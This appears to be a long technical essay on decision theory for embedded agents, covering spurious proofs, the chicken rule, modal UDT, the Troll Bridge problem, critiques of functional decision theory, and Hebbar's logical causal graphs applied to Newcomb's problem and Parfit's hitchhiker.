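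The same argument can't be reversed to show that the agent takes the $10. A reader asked why in the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), an online instalment of the same work, and Demski replied that the asymmetry comes from the agent's code. The agent returns 5 if it finds a certain proof, and returns 10 only if it searches and doesn't find one. Its proof system can't rule out finding one without assuming its own consistency. Demski also mentioned that someone once seriously proposed an agent much like this one. A programmer who had never heard of spurious proofs could easily write such an agent.

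Some natural fixes don't work. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent that looks at short proofs first and acts on the first one that compares the two bills. In this example it takes the $10, because the proof that $10 yields 10 is very short. But if someone rewrites the universe's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely does, and the agent finds the spurious one first. Making the agent uncertain doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can reason the same way within that 95%.

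Another reader suggested that the agent should always keep a tiny chance of taking each bill, and ignore any proof to the contrary. Garrabrant replied with a case where two agents with the same code face this choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Each ignores proofs about its own action, but by Löb's theorem it can still prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes the $10 look worthless. It can also prove that its twin makes the same choice it does, which makes the $10 look better. If an agent with conflicting proofs defaults to the $5, both take the $5. The reader objected that if both agents have a tiny chance of doing something else, neither can prove that their choices match. But Garrabrant's example still shows that the fix depends on being able to separate the agent from its environment.

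### Taking whatever one proves one won't take

The best-known repair is in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Slepnev published in December 2011 and which he credits to Nesov and himself. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. No computer can do this, but an agent with such a device could find out whether a proof exists without limiting its length. Let S be the agent's proof system. The agent works as follows:

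1. If S proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Slepnev calls step 1 playing chicken with the universe, so the repair is often called the chicken rule. Nesov had formulated it that April as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

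Suppose S is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements. If S proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent would take it, and S would have proved something false. So S can't prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. S does prove, from the universe's code, that taking the $10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would thereby prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, which it can't. So the spurious proof doesn't exist, and the agent takes the $10. Slepnev uses the same argument to show that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

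If S is sound, step 1 never causes the agent to do anything. It only ensures that the agent can't work out in advance what it will do. The agent's action is still determined, and someone who reasons in a stronger system that assumes S is sound can prove what it is. Step 1 therefore makes precise the previous section's idea that an agent can compare its options sensibly as long as it doesn't know which one it will take. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that the agent must also be able to tell which of two utilities is larger, which the oracle can't always settle if utilities can be any real number.

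### Searching from the best outcome down

The other repair changes the order of the search. Soares and Fallenstein arrive at it in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* after considering a diagram much like Yudkowsky and Soares's G. To build one, they would have needed two things they didn't have. The first was a way to recognize the agent's algorithm even in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code. The second was a rule for how a change to one algorithm affects another that doesn't refer to it, such as the algorithm of an opponent who relies on a rough model of the agent.

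The second attempt doesn't need a diagram, because the environment is already a program with the agent inside it. The agent considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it goes through the actions and returns the first action a for which PA proves "if A() = a then E() = o", where E is the environment's program. If no such proof exists for any outcome, it returns the first action in its list of actions.

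In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent first looks for an action that yields the best outcome, 3. Neither cooperating nor defecting yields 3, because the copy would make the same choice, and the agent would get 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. The agent moves on to 2, proves that cooperating yields it, and cooperates. Like Slepnev's version, this procedure needs a halting oracle, so nobody could run it, and Soares and Fallenstein intend it as a definition of the best choice.

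One argument, credited to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, is that spurious proofs can't hurt this agent. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take action a. Then PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list, since anything follows from a false supposition. The agent therefore stops at the best outcome and returns either a or some other action that provably leads there. It can't return a, because PA would then have proved something false. So it returns the other action and gets the best outcome.

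That argument applies only when the agent is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always returns Low, though its options are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. Someone uses the algorithm to find the program's best option. PA easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it picks Med. Slepnev had warned in 2010 that his method would fail if one agent used it to reason about another. This failure counts against treating proof search as a general theory of what would happen if a program returned something else.

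### Versions in provability logic

Researchers later rewrote these agents in *provability logic*, a small formal language with a symbol that means "PA proves that". Logicians call languages with such symbols modal, so this work is called *modal decision theory*. *From halting oracles to modal logic* works through the translation for an agent with two actions and two outcomes. An ordinary computer can calculate what such agents do, because an algorithm can determine whether a formula follows from the rules of provability logic.

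Löb's theorem can also help an agent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes players that can read each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, although one might expect it to search forever or give up and defect. If there is a proof that the copy cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so does the copy. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists.

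The main theorem about modal updateless decision theory is that it gets the best outcome available to any agent, under two conditions:

- The outcome must depend only on the agent's action, and not on which program produced the action. PA must be able to prove this.
- The agent must be able to use enough true axioms beyond those of PA. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a strong enough axiom about consistency will do. The weakest one states that PA is consistent, the next that PA is still consistent with that axiom added, and so on. This works both for the agent that starts with the best outcome and for the one that plays chicken.

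Some problems require a stronger axiom than others, and no single version of the agent is best at every problem that meets the first condition. For any version, one can build a world that computes what that version would do and gives the best outcome only to agents that do something else.

The first condition excludes many versions of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor runs the agent's program, any two agents who one-box get the same amount. But suppose she fills box B only if she can *prove* that the agent will one-box. Then an agent whose code is easy to analyse might get the million, while another who also one-boxes but has code that is harder to analyse does not. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an agent that assumes a stronger consistency axiom at each stage of its search. In some environments that use a stronger proof system to predict this agent, a program that always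 returns the same action does better.

The theorem also gives less support to policy-conditional beliefs than it might appear to. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the agent asks what would happen if it acted differently, while the theorem is about whether a *different agent* would have done better. An agent can pass that test with false beliefs about the options it rejects, as long as it chooses the right one.

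### The Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent ends up with a bizarre belief about the option it rejects. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the simplest version means that the agent's proof system, PA, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

- not crossing: 0
- crossing if PA is consistent: +10
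- crossing if PA is inconsistent: −10

Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so the bridge should be safe. The agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove, and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that this agent proves the bridge will blow up if it crosses. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10".

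1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent can prove that not crossing yields 0, so it would cross only if PA proved that crossing yields +10.
4. PA would then prove both that crossing yields −10 and that crossing yields +10, and so it would prove that the agent doesn't cross.
5. But PA can also retrace the search that led the agent to cross, so it would prove that the agent does cross. PA would be inconsistent.
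6. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and the utility would be −10.
7. So if PA proves B, then B is true.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent compares −10 with 0 and takes the stream. This is a sensible decision for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. The belief behind the decision is much harder to defend, because the agent is certain that crossing would be disastrous when it ought to be unsure. It also reasons as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

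One reader rewrote the argument to make it sound sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. *Troll Bridge*'s author replied that a chess player who wants to know what a move would lead to shouldn't start by assuming that only a lunatic would play it. She might then reject the move for seeming insane, even though it seems that way only because she rejects it.

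In a second version, the agent makes a clearly bad decision. It uses probabilities, and gives probability zero to anything it can refute. If its probability of crossing is zero it crosses, and if its probability of not crossing is zero it doesn't cross. Otherwise it maximizes expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it should cross. But it concludes by a similar argument from Löb's theorem that crossing yields −10 for certain, so it refuses. It would still refuse if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001. An agent that learns by experience may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it discovers the proof.

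So replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough, though it does seem to help with a related problem, in which an agent tries to establish that it will keep its good properties over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility.

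Another approach is to give the agent a logic in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to three rules and to sentences that refer to their own provability. Roughly, the rules are that the system proves whatever follows from what it proves, that it can prove that it has proved something, and that all its theorems count as provable. The paper proposes logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the theorem. Such a logic might block the bad arguments, but the agent would still need a way to find out what depends on its choice.

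Every agent in this section evaluates an action by adding "I take this action" to what it knows and seeing what follows. *Troll Bridge* puts this method in doubt. Evidential agents use the same method, and *Troll Bridge* compares its problem to the smoking lesion, because in both the agent avoids an action that would be a sign of an internal defect. The chicken rule was supposed to make the method safe. It removes the spurious proof about the $10, but the agents that refuse to cross the bridge either use the rule or have equivalent protection. Dropping the rule would bring back the more common kind of spurious proof, so *Troll Bridge* suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals may be necessary after all.

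### Predictors without source code

Troll Bridge is a contrived problem, and its author admits that agents may have to fail at it. A more ordinary limitation is that the agent needs the environment's code and must be able to find the proofs.

An agent that reasons by proof can sometimes handle chance in its environment. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Their algorithm looks for proofs of definite outcomes, so it can't handle this opponent directly. But the environment's program could return the agent's average payoff instead of a single result. The agent could then prove that cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and that defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it would cooperate. These proofs require the 80% figure to be in the program already.

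In the original version of Newcomb's problem, nobody has written such a program, and one cannot prove from the predictor's record what she would have predicted if the agent had chosen differently. Slepnev and Nesov's agent would find no proof for either action and give up. Soares and Fallenstein's would return the first action on its list. One could add an axiom that the prediction matches the choice, but that would again supply the dependence by hand. Slepnev thought the approach worked well for "fair" problems, where the relevant proofs are easy, but had no good answer even for slightly unfair ones, such as a prisoner's dilemma between two different programs.

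An agent could instead assign probabilities to conditionals that it can't prove, but accurate probabilities wouldn't be enough. The reader who found the limit in Slepnev's argument gave an example in which the world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An agent is 99% sure that action 1 yields 1 and that action 2 yields 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5, which makes both conditionals true.

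## Dependence from running the same computation

An agent who can't prove what her environment will do may still know that some part of it performs the same calculation she does. That knowledge was enough in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, where the world ran agent() twice and the two results had to match. If it is enough in general, an agent could find p and q by looking for other places where her function runs, without imagining a world with different arithmetic.

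### The two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares define the behaviour of two physical systems as subjunctively dependent on a function when both systems compute it. Their example is two distant calculators working out the same sum. Someone who has seen one answer can be fairly sure of the other, but not certain, because a cosmic ray might have hit a circuit or she might have misread the display. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise hold that an imperfect predictor's mistakes weaken the dependence but don't remove it.

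Two calculators can agree without a common cause. Any two on Earth have a lot of history in common, but aliens on the far side of the universe could discover arithmetic for themselves, and their calculators would agree with ours. Yudkowsky and Soares also count ordinary causation as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. Coincidences don't count as subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the scribe could have bought a green one without changing the colour of the one in Tokyo.

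The scribe doesn't fit the definition very well, though. She copies the answer without doing the addition, so she isn't computing the same function as the calculator. She qualifies only under a broader test, that her writing would have been different if the answer had been different. This test is itself a counterfactual of the kind the agent was trying to derive. The narrower test, whether two machines compute the same function, is more promising as a foundation because someone could in principle apply it by examining the machines, without supposing anything impossible.

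*Cheating Death in Damascus* relies on the broader test. In the title story, Death predicts which city the agent will be in and goes there to kill her. He might run a copy of her procedure or look her up in an appointment book. The paper treats his destination as dependent on her procedure either way, as long as she thinks the book is reliable, because the book lists Damascus only if her procedure's output is to stay there.

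### Why the exact copy is easy

Dai pointed out that when an agent and her copy both run program S on input X, any supposition about what S returns applies to both of them. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the copies as moving in "subjunctive lock-step" and requires any theory of logical counterfactuals to respect this. So p is 1 and q is 0, and the agent doesn't need to measure how similar the programs are. Much else about the impossible world is unclear, but none of it affects her payoff.

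Two runs of the same computation are guaranteed to give the same output only if their inputs are also the same. An agent who can tell whether she is inside a predictor's simulation could one-box there, two-box outside it, and leave with $1,001,000.

Slightly different inputs need not matter. One commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, imagines a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one. The twin's program is in a language exactly like the agent's, except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. The agent reasons as follows:

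1. Suppose my procedure cooperates in my situation. It does so through some sequence of steps.
2. If I swap "red" and "blue" throughout that sequence, I get another legitimate sequence. So my procedure also cooperates in the blue room.
3. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does. So my twin cooperates.
4. By the same reasoning, if my procedure defects, my twin defects.

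She therefore cooperates. This is a short proof of the kind described in the last section. Step 2 works only if the procedure treats the two colours alike, so the argument would fail if the procedure contained a line of code instructing it to cooperate in red rooms.

The case is harder when the twin only resembles the agent. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a twin who is psychologically identical to the agent until the dilemma begins, and who then defects. If the agent also defects, it seems they were running the same algorithm, which is a reason to cooperate. If the agent cooperates, they were running different algorithms, which is a reason to defect. This problem can't arise with two copies of a deterministic program given the same input, because they always do the same thing. It arises only when the evidence that two people run the same algorithm is that they have behaved alike so far.

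### The same outputs by another method

A mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so two programs that pair them the same way compute the same function, however differently they work inside. Calculators of different designs can compute the same function, and so can two methods of sorting a list or two chess programs that always pick the same move. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), which defends a modified functional decision theory, accepts such cases as equivalent.

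No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same outputs, so *Pragmatic FDT* recommends testing. The agent tries a wide range of inputs, looks hard for one on which the two programs differ, and provisionally treats them as equivalent if she doesn't find one. The paper also allows partial matches. Thermostats from rival manufacturers may share no circuitry but turn on the heating under the same conditions, and that may be all an agent needs to know.

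Outputs can also match without one depending on the other. Suppose someone carved "one-box" on a stone a century ago, and the agent's procedure returns "one-box" today. The stone and the agent agree on this input, but nobody thinks the stone would have read "two-box" if she had chosen differently. Now suppose the carver had first simulated the agent and carved the result. The prediction on the stone would then depend on her procedure, as in the appointment book example. The stone looks the same in both cases, so the agent has to know how the words got there to tell whether they depend on her procedure.

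### Predictors who don't run the agent's function

A predictor may use a rough model of the agent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* still requires the prediction to vary with the agent's output, but acknowledges that there is no full theory of similarity between functions. Measuring how often two functions agree can't replace such a theory. A model might match the agent on nine problems out of ten because it copies most of her reasoning, or because it always predicts "cooperate" and she usually cooperates.

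Other predictors use no model at all. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes one who knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and who predicts only from where the agent comes from. Another predicts from the agent's past behaviour. A third paints a box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle to leave it behind. None of them runs anything like the agent's algorithm, but each can do better than chance, which is enough to create a Newcomb problem. MacAskill thinks most possible predictors are like this. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats their success as a mere statistical regularity and recommends taking both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing was a large part of the case for the theory.

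A functional decision theorist could accept this conclusion, as Demski suggested to MacAskill. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts it for the predictor who relies on nationality. The agent's choice can't change her nationality, so she should two-box. A Scot who realizes this does best, since the predictor expects her to one-box and she takes both boxes. The blue-eyed agent two-boxed for the same reason. This position is consistent, but MacAskill objects that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation or some other method.

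The agent could instead measure similarity statistically, by asking how likely another process is to return a particular output given that her own procedure returns one-boxing. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns functional decision theory into an updateless version of evidential decision theory. If the predictor checks for a gene that is common among two-boxers, learning that her procedure one-boxes is evidence that the agent lacks the gene, so she one-boxes, which functional decision theorists consider a mistake. She could exclude genes and lesions by counting only correlations with other algorithms. But suppose an algorithm checks people for the smoking lesion and, if it finds one, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. She would then give up smoking because the correlation runs through an algorithm, even though smoking itself still does no harm. The presence of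 an algorithm in the causal chain therefore can't be what separates predictors from lesions.

MacAskill's next objection starts with a physical process that causes both a tendency to one-box and money in the box. The process is gradually made more complicated until it amounts to someone predicting the agent. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch the recommendation from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible.

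This is less damaging than it looks, because any theory that compares expected utilities will switch its recommendation when one option overtakes another. *Pragmatic FDT* also has the agent weigh each supposed equivalence by the probability that it is real. Let r be the probability that the predictor runs an equivalent of the agent's procedure, and suppose that otherwise the chance of a full box is the same whatever the agent does. Then p − q = r. The agent should one-box if r exceeds 0.001 and, in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperate if r exceeds 0.5. As the process becomes more like a predictor, r can rise smoothly, and only the choice changes abruptly. But this assumes that there is a fact about whether the predictor runs an equivalent procedure, since otherwise r isn't the probability of anything.

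### Whether physics settles what a system computes

MacAskill denies that there is a fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function. He asks the reader to imagine a calculator from a foreign country that is like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. If "−" has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses the sign, so the two calculators compute different functions. But perhaps people in that country write positive numbers with a "−" and negative numbers without one. Then both calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation. The foreign calculator's circuits are the same on either interpretation. In MacAskill's view, there are just two physical processes, and which functions they compute depends on how someone chooses to read them.

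Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would then also depend on how its symbols are read, and she should one-box if it does on a given reading and two-box if it doesn't. MacAskill acknowledges that philosophers have developed accounts of physical computation, but most of them match physical states to steps of a computation, and there are usually many ways to do that. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice.

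*Pragmatic FDT* replies that the agent doesn't need to know what the minus sign means, because two functions count as equivalent if reversibly relabeling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. The two calculators pass this test whatever their users intended. The commenter who gave the example of the red and blue rooms similarly tests whether knowing one output helps to work out the other.

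This deals with the calculators, but it gives the agent a lot of freedom to relabel. If she faces a single choice between two options, anything that can be in one of two states will match her under some labelling. For example, if she one-boxes while a traffic light outside is green, she can label green "one-box" and red "two-box", and the light's output then matches hers.

To exclude such cases, *Pragmatic FDT* requires an equivalence that the agent can exploit. She has to understand how a change in her own outputs would alter the other process and, through it, her payoff. She should also check a predictor's claims, with randomized trials if possible, to make sure the predictor isn't just relying on a superficial correlation. If she finds no such equivalence, she falls back on causal decision theory. For example, nobody has proposed an equivalence between an agent's brain and the US economy.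 The requirement is sensible practical advice, and it excludes the traffic light. But to apply it, the agent has to ask how the light would respond to a different choice, so she must already have a view about dependence before she can say which equivalences count.

Another reply is that everyone has this problem. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* proposes an alternative to logical counterfactuals. In a discussion of the post, a critic asked how to find a "subprogram" in a world made of a grid of Game of Life cells. People can build working computers out of such cells, and the critic wanted a definition that would also pick out the programs running on those computers. The poster hadn't solved this but denied having introduced the problem, because a functional agent would also have to recognize her own function inside such a grid. Outside decision theory, anyone who thinks that being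 in pain consists in running a certain computation needs facts about which lumps of matter run it, and those facts must exclude the US economy. Another commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog adds that causal diagrams have a similar problem at their foundations, since nobody has a fully satisfying account of what an intervention is.

This shows that MacAskill's objection would prove a great deal if it succeeded, which is a good reason to suspect that some interpretations of a physical system are better than others, but it doesn't tell the agent which ones. A functional agent can't choose between the boxes unless every reasonable interpretation gives the same answer, whereas a causal decision theorist can choose without any opinion about what computes what. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they talk about functions only to simplify their exposition and remain agnostic about what functions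 are. That seems fair for two identical calculators, but less so when the recommendation depends on whether two systems compute the same function.

### Correlation that survives a choice of source code

Under one proposed definition, which doesn't mention shared functions, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on a correlation that nobody could break by choosing the agent's source code. Suppose an engineer can install any program in the agent. If the predictor simulates that program, the prediction will match the agent's choice whichever program she installs. But if the predictor goes by eye colour and expects blue-eyed agents to two-box, she can break the correlation by installing a one-boxing program in a blue-eyed agent. The definition gives the expected answer in both cases, and applying it doesn't require a test for when two algorithms are the same.

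A published criticism of this definition describes a predictor who has watched the agent play a hundred earlier rounds and predicts one-boxing if the agent one-boxed in more than half of them. The predictor runs no model of the agent. The critic argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition still covers this predictor, because the agent's earlier selves ran the same procedure as her present self and the predictor has observed its outputs. If so, MacAskill was wrong to group predictors who go by past behaviour with those who go by nationality. The critic knows of no important case that the new definition covers and the old one misses. He also objects to defining dependence in terms of predictors, since two systems can depend on the same function when neither is predicting anything.

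The proposer answered that an agent who can change her strategy between rounds should not regard her next choice as tied to the prediction. The critic's own analysis supports this. An agent who one-boxes in slightly more than half of the rounds and two-boxes in the rest finds the million every time and averages almost $1,000,500. To do this, her procedure has to take the history of the game as an input and return different choices in different rounds. The prediction then depends on the procedure's outputs for earlier inputs, not on its output for the present one. If her procedure ignores the history, its input is effectively the same each time, and her next choice is again tied to her past choices.

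The definition has two further weaknesses. First, functional decision theory is supposed to apply to people, who don't choose their own source code. Second, if the engineer installs a new program after the predictor has simulated the old one, even a perfect simulation won't match the new one. So the definition has to imagine her choosing the code before the prediction, when the connection between code and prediction is an ordinary causal one.

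Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of their theory in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But by the time she faces the boxes, the predictor has already modelled her actual function. For the prediction to match the new function, she has to imagine that the model of her actual function behaved like the new one, which is another logical counterfactual.

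### A shorter description of the world

*Can subjunctive dependence emerge from a simplicity prior?* raises the possibility that agents with such a prior might believe in subjunctive dependence by default, even though most of the literature treats it as an extra that needs special justification. A *simplicity prior* is a set of starting beliefs that favours hypotheses with short descriptions, usually by halving a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description. If two physical systems compute the same function, a world-model can store that function once and refer to it twice. This makes it shorter than a purely physical model, which would represent the function separately in each system, so the prior favours it.

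Some invented figures illustrate how strong the effect could be. Suppose the agent's decision procedure takes 10,000 bits to describe, the rest of the agent and the rest of the predictor take 200 bits each, and a reference to something already in the model takes 20 bits. The third column shows what happens to the prediction if the agent changes her own output in the model and recalculates everything the model derives from it.

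| World-model | Length in bits | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the procedure separately in each | 20,400 | None |
| Stores it once and refers to it in both | 10,440 | Depends on where she makes the change |
| Describes the agent, then the predictor as containing a copy | 10,420 | Changes to match |
| Describes the predictor, then the agent as containing a copy | 10,420 | None |

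The model with separate procedures is nearly 10,000 bits longer than any of the others, so its prior probability is lower by a factor of about 2^10,000. All four models predict the same observations, so experience won't change their relative probabilities. An agent with this prior will be practically certain that the prediction matches her choice.

But she can't derive p and q from certainty about the match. The last two models are equally long, and she should one-box according to one and two-box according to the other. The model with a single stored procedure is 20 bits longer than these, but a different language for writing hypotheses could easily make it shorter. A program can also call a procedure twice while storing it only once, and overriding the result of one call doesn't change the result of the other.

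Errors can make a model with a shared function shorter than one in which one calculator copies the other. Suppose two calculators do the same 1,000 sums, and each gets ten wrong, though never the same ones. Specifying which ten answers are wrong takes about 78 bits. If both calculators refer to a stored rule for addition, the model needs two such lists, or 156 bits. If the second calculator copies the first, the model needs 78 bits for the first one's errors and another 138 for the twenty places where the second differs from the first, or 216 bits in total. The shared rule therefore saves 60 bits on errors, which is more than the 20 bits needed for the extra reference. So compression can supply some structure beyond the correlation itself, because it can favour a common source over a chain from one calculator to the other.

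The smoking lesion poses a difficulty because it has the same structure. The shortest model stores the lesion once and refers to it to explain both why someone smokes and why she gets cancer. In Newcomb's problem, the shortest model stores the decision procedure once and refers to it to explain both the choice and the prediction. An agent who wants to one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion problem has to identify her decision with the common source in the first and with one of its effects in the second. The description is the same length wherever she locates her decision in it, so its length gives her no basis for this distinction.

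## Reading the dependence off a graph of logical facts

An agent who knows that her choice and a prediction are correlated still has to decide which to treat as depending on the other, or whether both depend on something else. Functional decision theory relies on the diagram G to specify this. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that a functional agent has to know the effects of interventions on logical variables, which would require "something like a formal theory of logical causality".

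In *Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post from March 2026, the researcher Vivek Hebbar sketches a theory that uses a *logical causal graph*, a diagram whose nodes include logical facts and whose arrows show which facts to change when the agent supposes that another is different. He starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others. For example, "My algorithm one-boxes" seems to cause the predictor to put a million dollars in the box, and not the other way round. Similarly, in arithmetic, exactly two pairs of a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 (3 and 5, and 27 and 25), and this seems to be an effect of facts about particular powers, not a cause of them.

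One of Hebbar's cases shows why he isn't satisfied with physical arrows. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances and offers her a button each time. If at least two copies press it, she gets $1,000. If exactly one does, she loses $1. A causal agent who expects the other copies not to press imagines changing only her own choice, so she expects pressing to lose her $1 and doesn't press. But three identical runs can't differ, so that loss is impossible. In a logical causal graph, one fact about what her program returns has arrows to all three choices, and supposing that it returns "press" changes them all.

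### Finding the direction of an arrow

Two facts are independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. They are *conditionally independent* given a third fact if this holds for someone who already knows the third. Statisticians use these relations to work out the direction of cause and effect without an experiment. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* illustrates this with an invented survey in which overweight people and heavy internet users both exercise less. About 14% of people use a certain website whether or not they are overweight, so weight and internet use are independent. If exercise influenced both, they would be correlated, so the arrows in the causal diagram must run from weight and internet use to exercise.

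Hebbar proposes to treat logical facts in the same way. For example, suppose the agent is uncertain about three facts: what her program S returns, whether the predictor's program has a bug, and what the predictor's program returns. The code determines all three, but she hasn't worked them out. She thinks the predictor's program always returns "two-box" if it has the bug, and otherwise runs S and reports the result. She thinks S is equally likely to return "one-box" or "two-box", and she gives the bug a 20% chance.

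| S returns | Bug | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | no | one-box | 40% |
| one-box | yes | two-box | 10% |
| two-box | no | two-box | 40% |
| two-box | yes | two-box | 10% |

The chance of a bug is 20% whichever answer S returns, so the bug and S's output are independent. The prediction is related to both. If she learns that the prediction is "two-box", the chance of a bug rises to a third (20% out of 60%). If she then learns that S returns "one-box", she can be certain of the bug, whereas if S returns "two-box" the chance falls back to 20%. Learning the prediction therefore makes the bug and S's output dependent. If the prediction caused them both, they would be correlated even before she learned it.

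In *A simple rule for causation*, published a few weeks earlier, Hebbar reduces this kind of reasoning to the rule that if something is related to A but independent of B, then A is not a cause of B. The bug is related to the prediction but independent of S's output, so the prediction doesn't cause the output. It doesn't follow that the output causes the prediction, because a common cause could also explain why they match. No third fact can rule out a common cause for certain. The agent has to look for facts related to S's output but not to the prediction, and grow more confident that the output causes the prediction if she can't find any.

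If she accepts an arrow from S's output to the prediction, she can read p and q off the graph. Supposing that S returns "one-box" gives an 80% chance of a full box, and supposing that it returns "two-box" gives a 0% chance, so she takes one box.

The rule also helps with an earlier puzzle, in which S estimated the value of each option and then printed the name of the better one. It was unclear whether supposing a different printout should change the prediction. If the predictor computes only the estimates, and S might have a bug in its last line that makes it print "two-box" regardless, then the bug is related to the printout but not to the prediction. So the printout doesn't cause the prediction, and the estimates cause both. If the predictor instead runs the whole of S, bug included, the bug is related to the prediction too, and is no longer evidence against an arrow from the printout to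 the prediction.

*What is causality to an evidential decision theorist?*, which takes a similar view of causation, gives a reason for including logical facts in the graph. Someone who knows every physical fact about two distant calculators, but not the answer to the sum they are both working out, should still expect them to agree. Physical causes therefore can't explain this correlation in that person's beliefs, but it can be explained by adding a node for the correct answer, with an arrow to each calculator.

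### Parfit's hitchhiker

Given a graph, the agent needs a rule for supposing that her procedure returns something else. Hebbar calls this rule the *logical do-operator*, by analogy with Pearl's, and applies it to Parfit's hitchhiker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. She is now safely in the city and has to decide whether to pay.

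In the logical causal graph, arrows run from "my algorithm pays" to the driver's decision, and from there to "I am in the city". In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an action lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed any of it. Here she has already observed something downstream of her choice. If she holds on to it, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses. If she forgets it before making the supposition, she gets a different answer:

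- If her algorithm pays, she has a 99% chance of rescue and an average loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990.
- If her algorithm refuses, she has a 1% chance of rescue and an average loss of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.

So she pays. An agent who knows she would refuse on arrival can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

Whether to forget downstream facts is separate from whether to cut the arrows leading into the choice, as Pearl's operator does. Hebbar therefore has four possible operators:

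| | Keep known downstream facts | Forget known downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Refuses to pay the driver | Pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Refuses (this is evidential decision theory) | Pays |

Hebbar isn't sure which of the two paying operators is better. They disagree when the choice and the prediction have a common cause. For example, suppose the predictor works out only S's estimates, which are equally likely to favour either option, and the bug in S's last line has a 20% chance of occurring. An agent who cuts the incoming arrows gives the box a 50% chance of being full whether she supposes that she one-boxes or two-boxes, so she takes both boxes. An agent who leaves the arrows gets p = 1, because S prints "one-box" only if the estimates favour it. Her q is 1/6, because in a sixth of the cases where S prints "two-box", the estimates favoured one-boxing and the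 bug changed the output. She therefore takes one box. Hebbar also expects the operator that leaves the arrows to be more favourable to cooperating with distant agents, whom one can't influence, because one's own cooperation is evidence of theirs.

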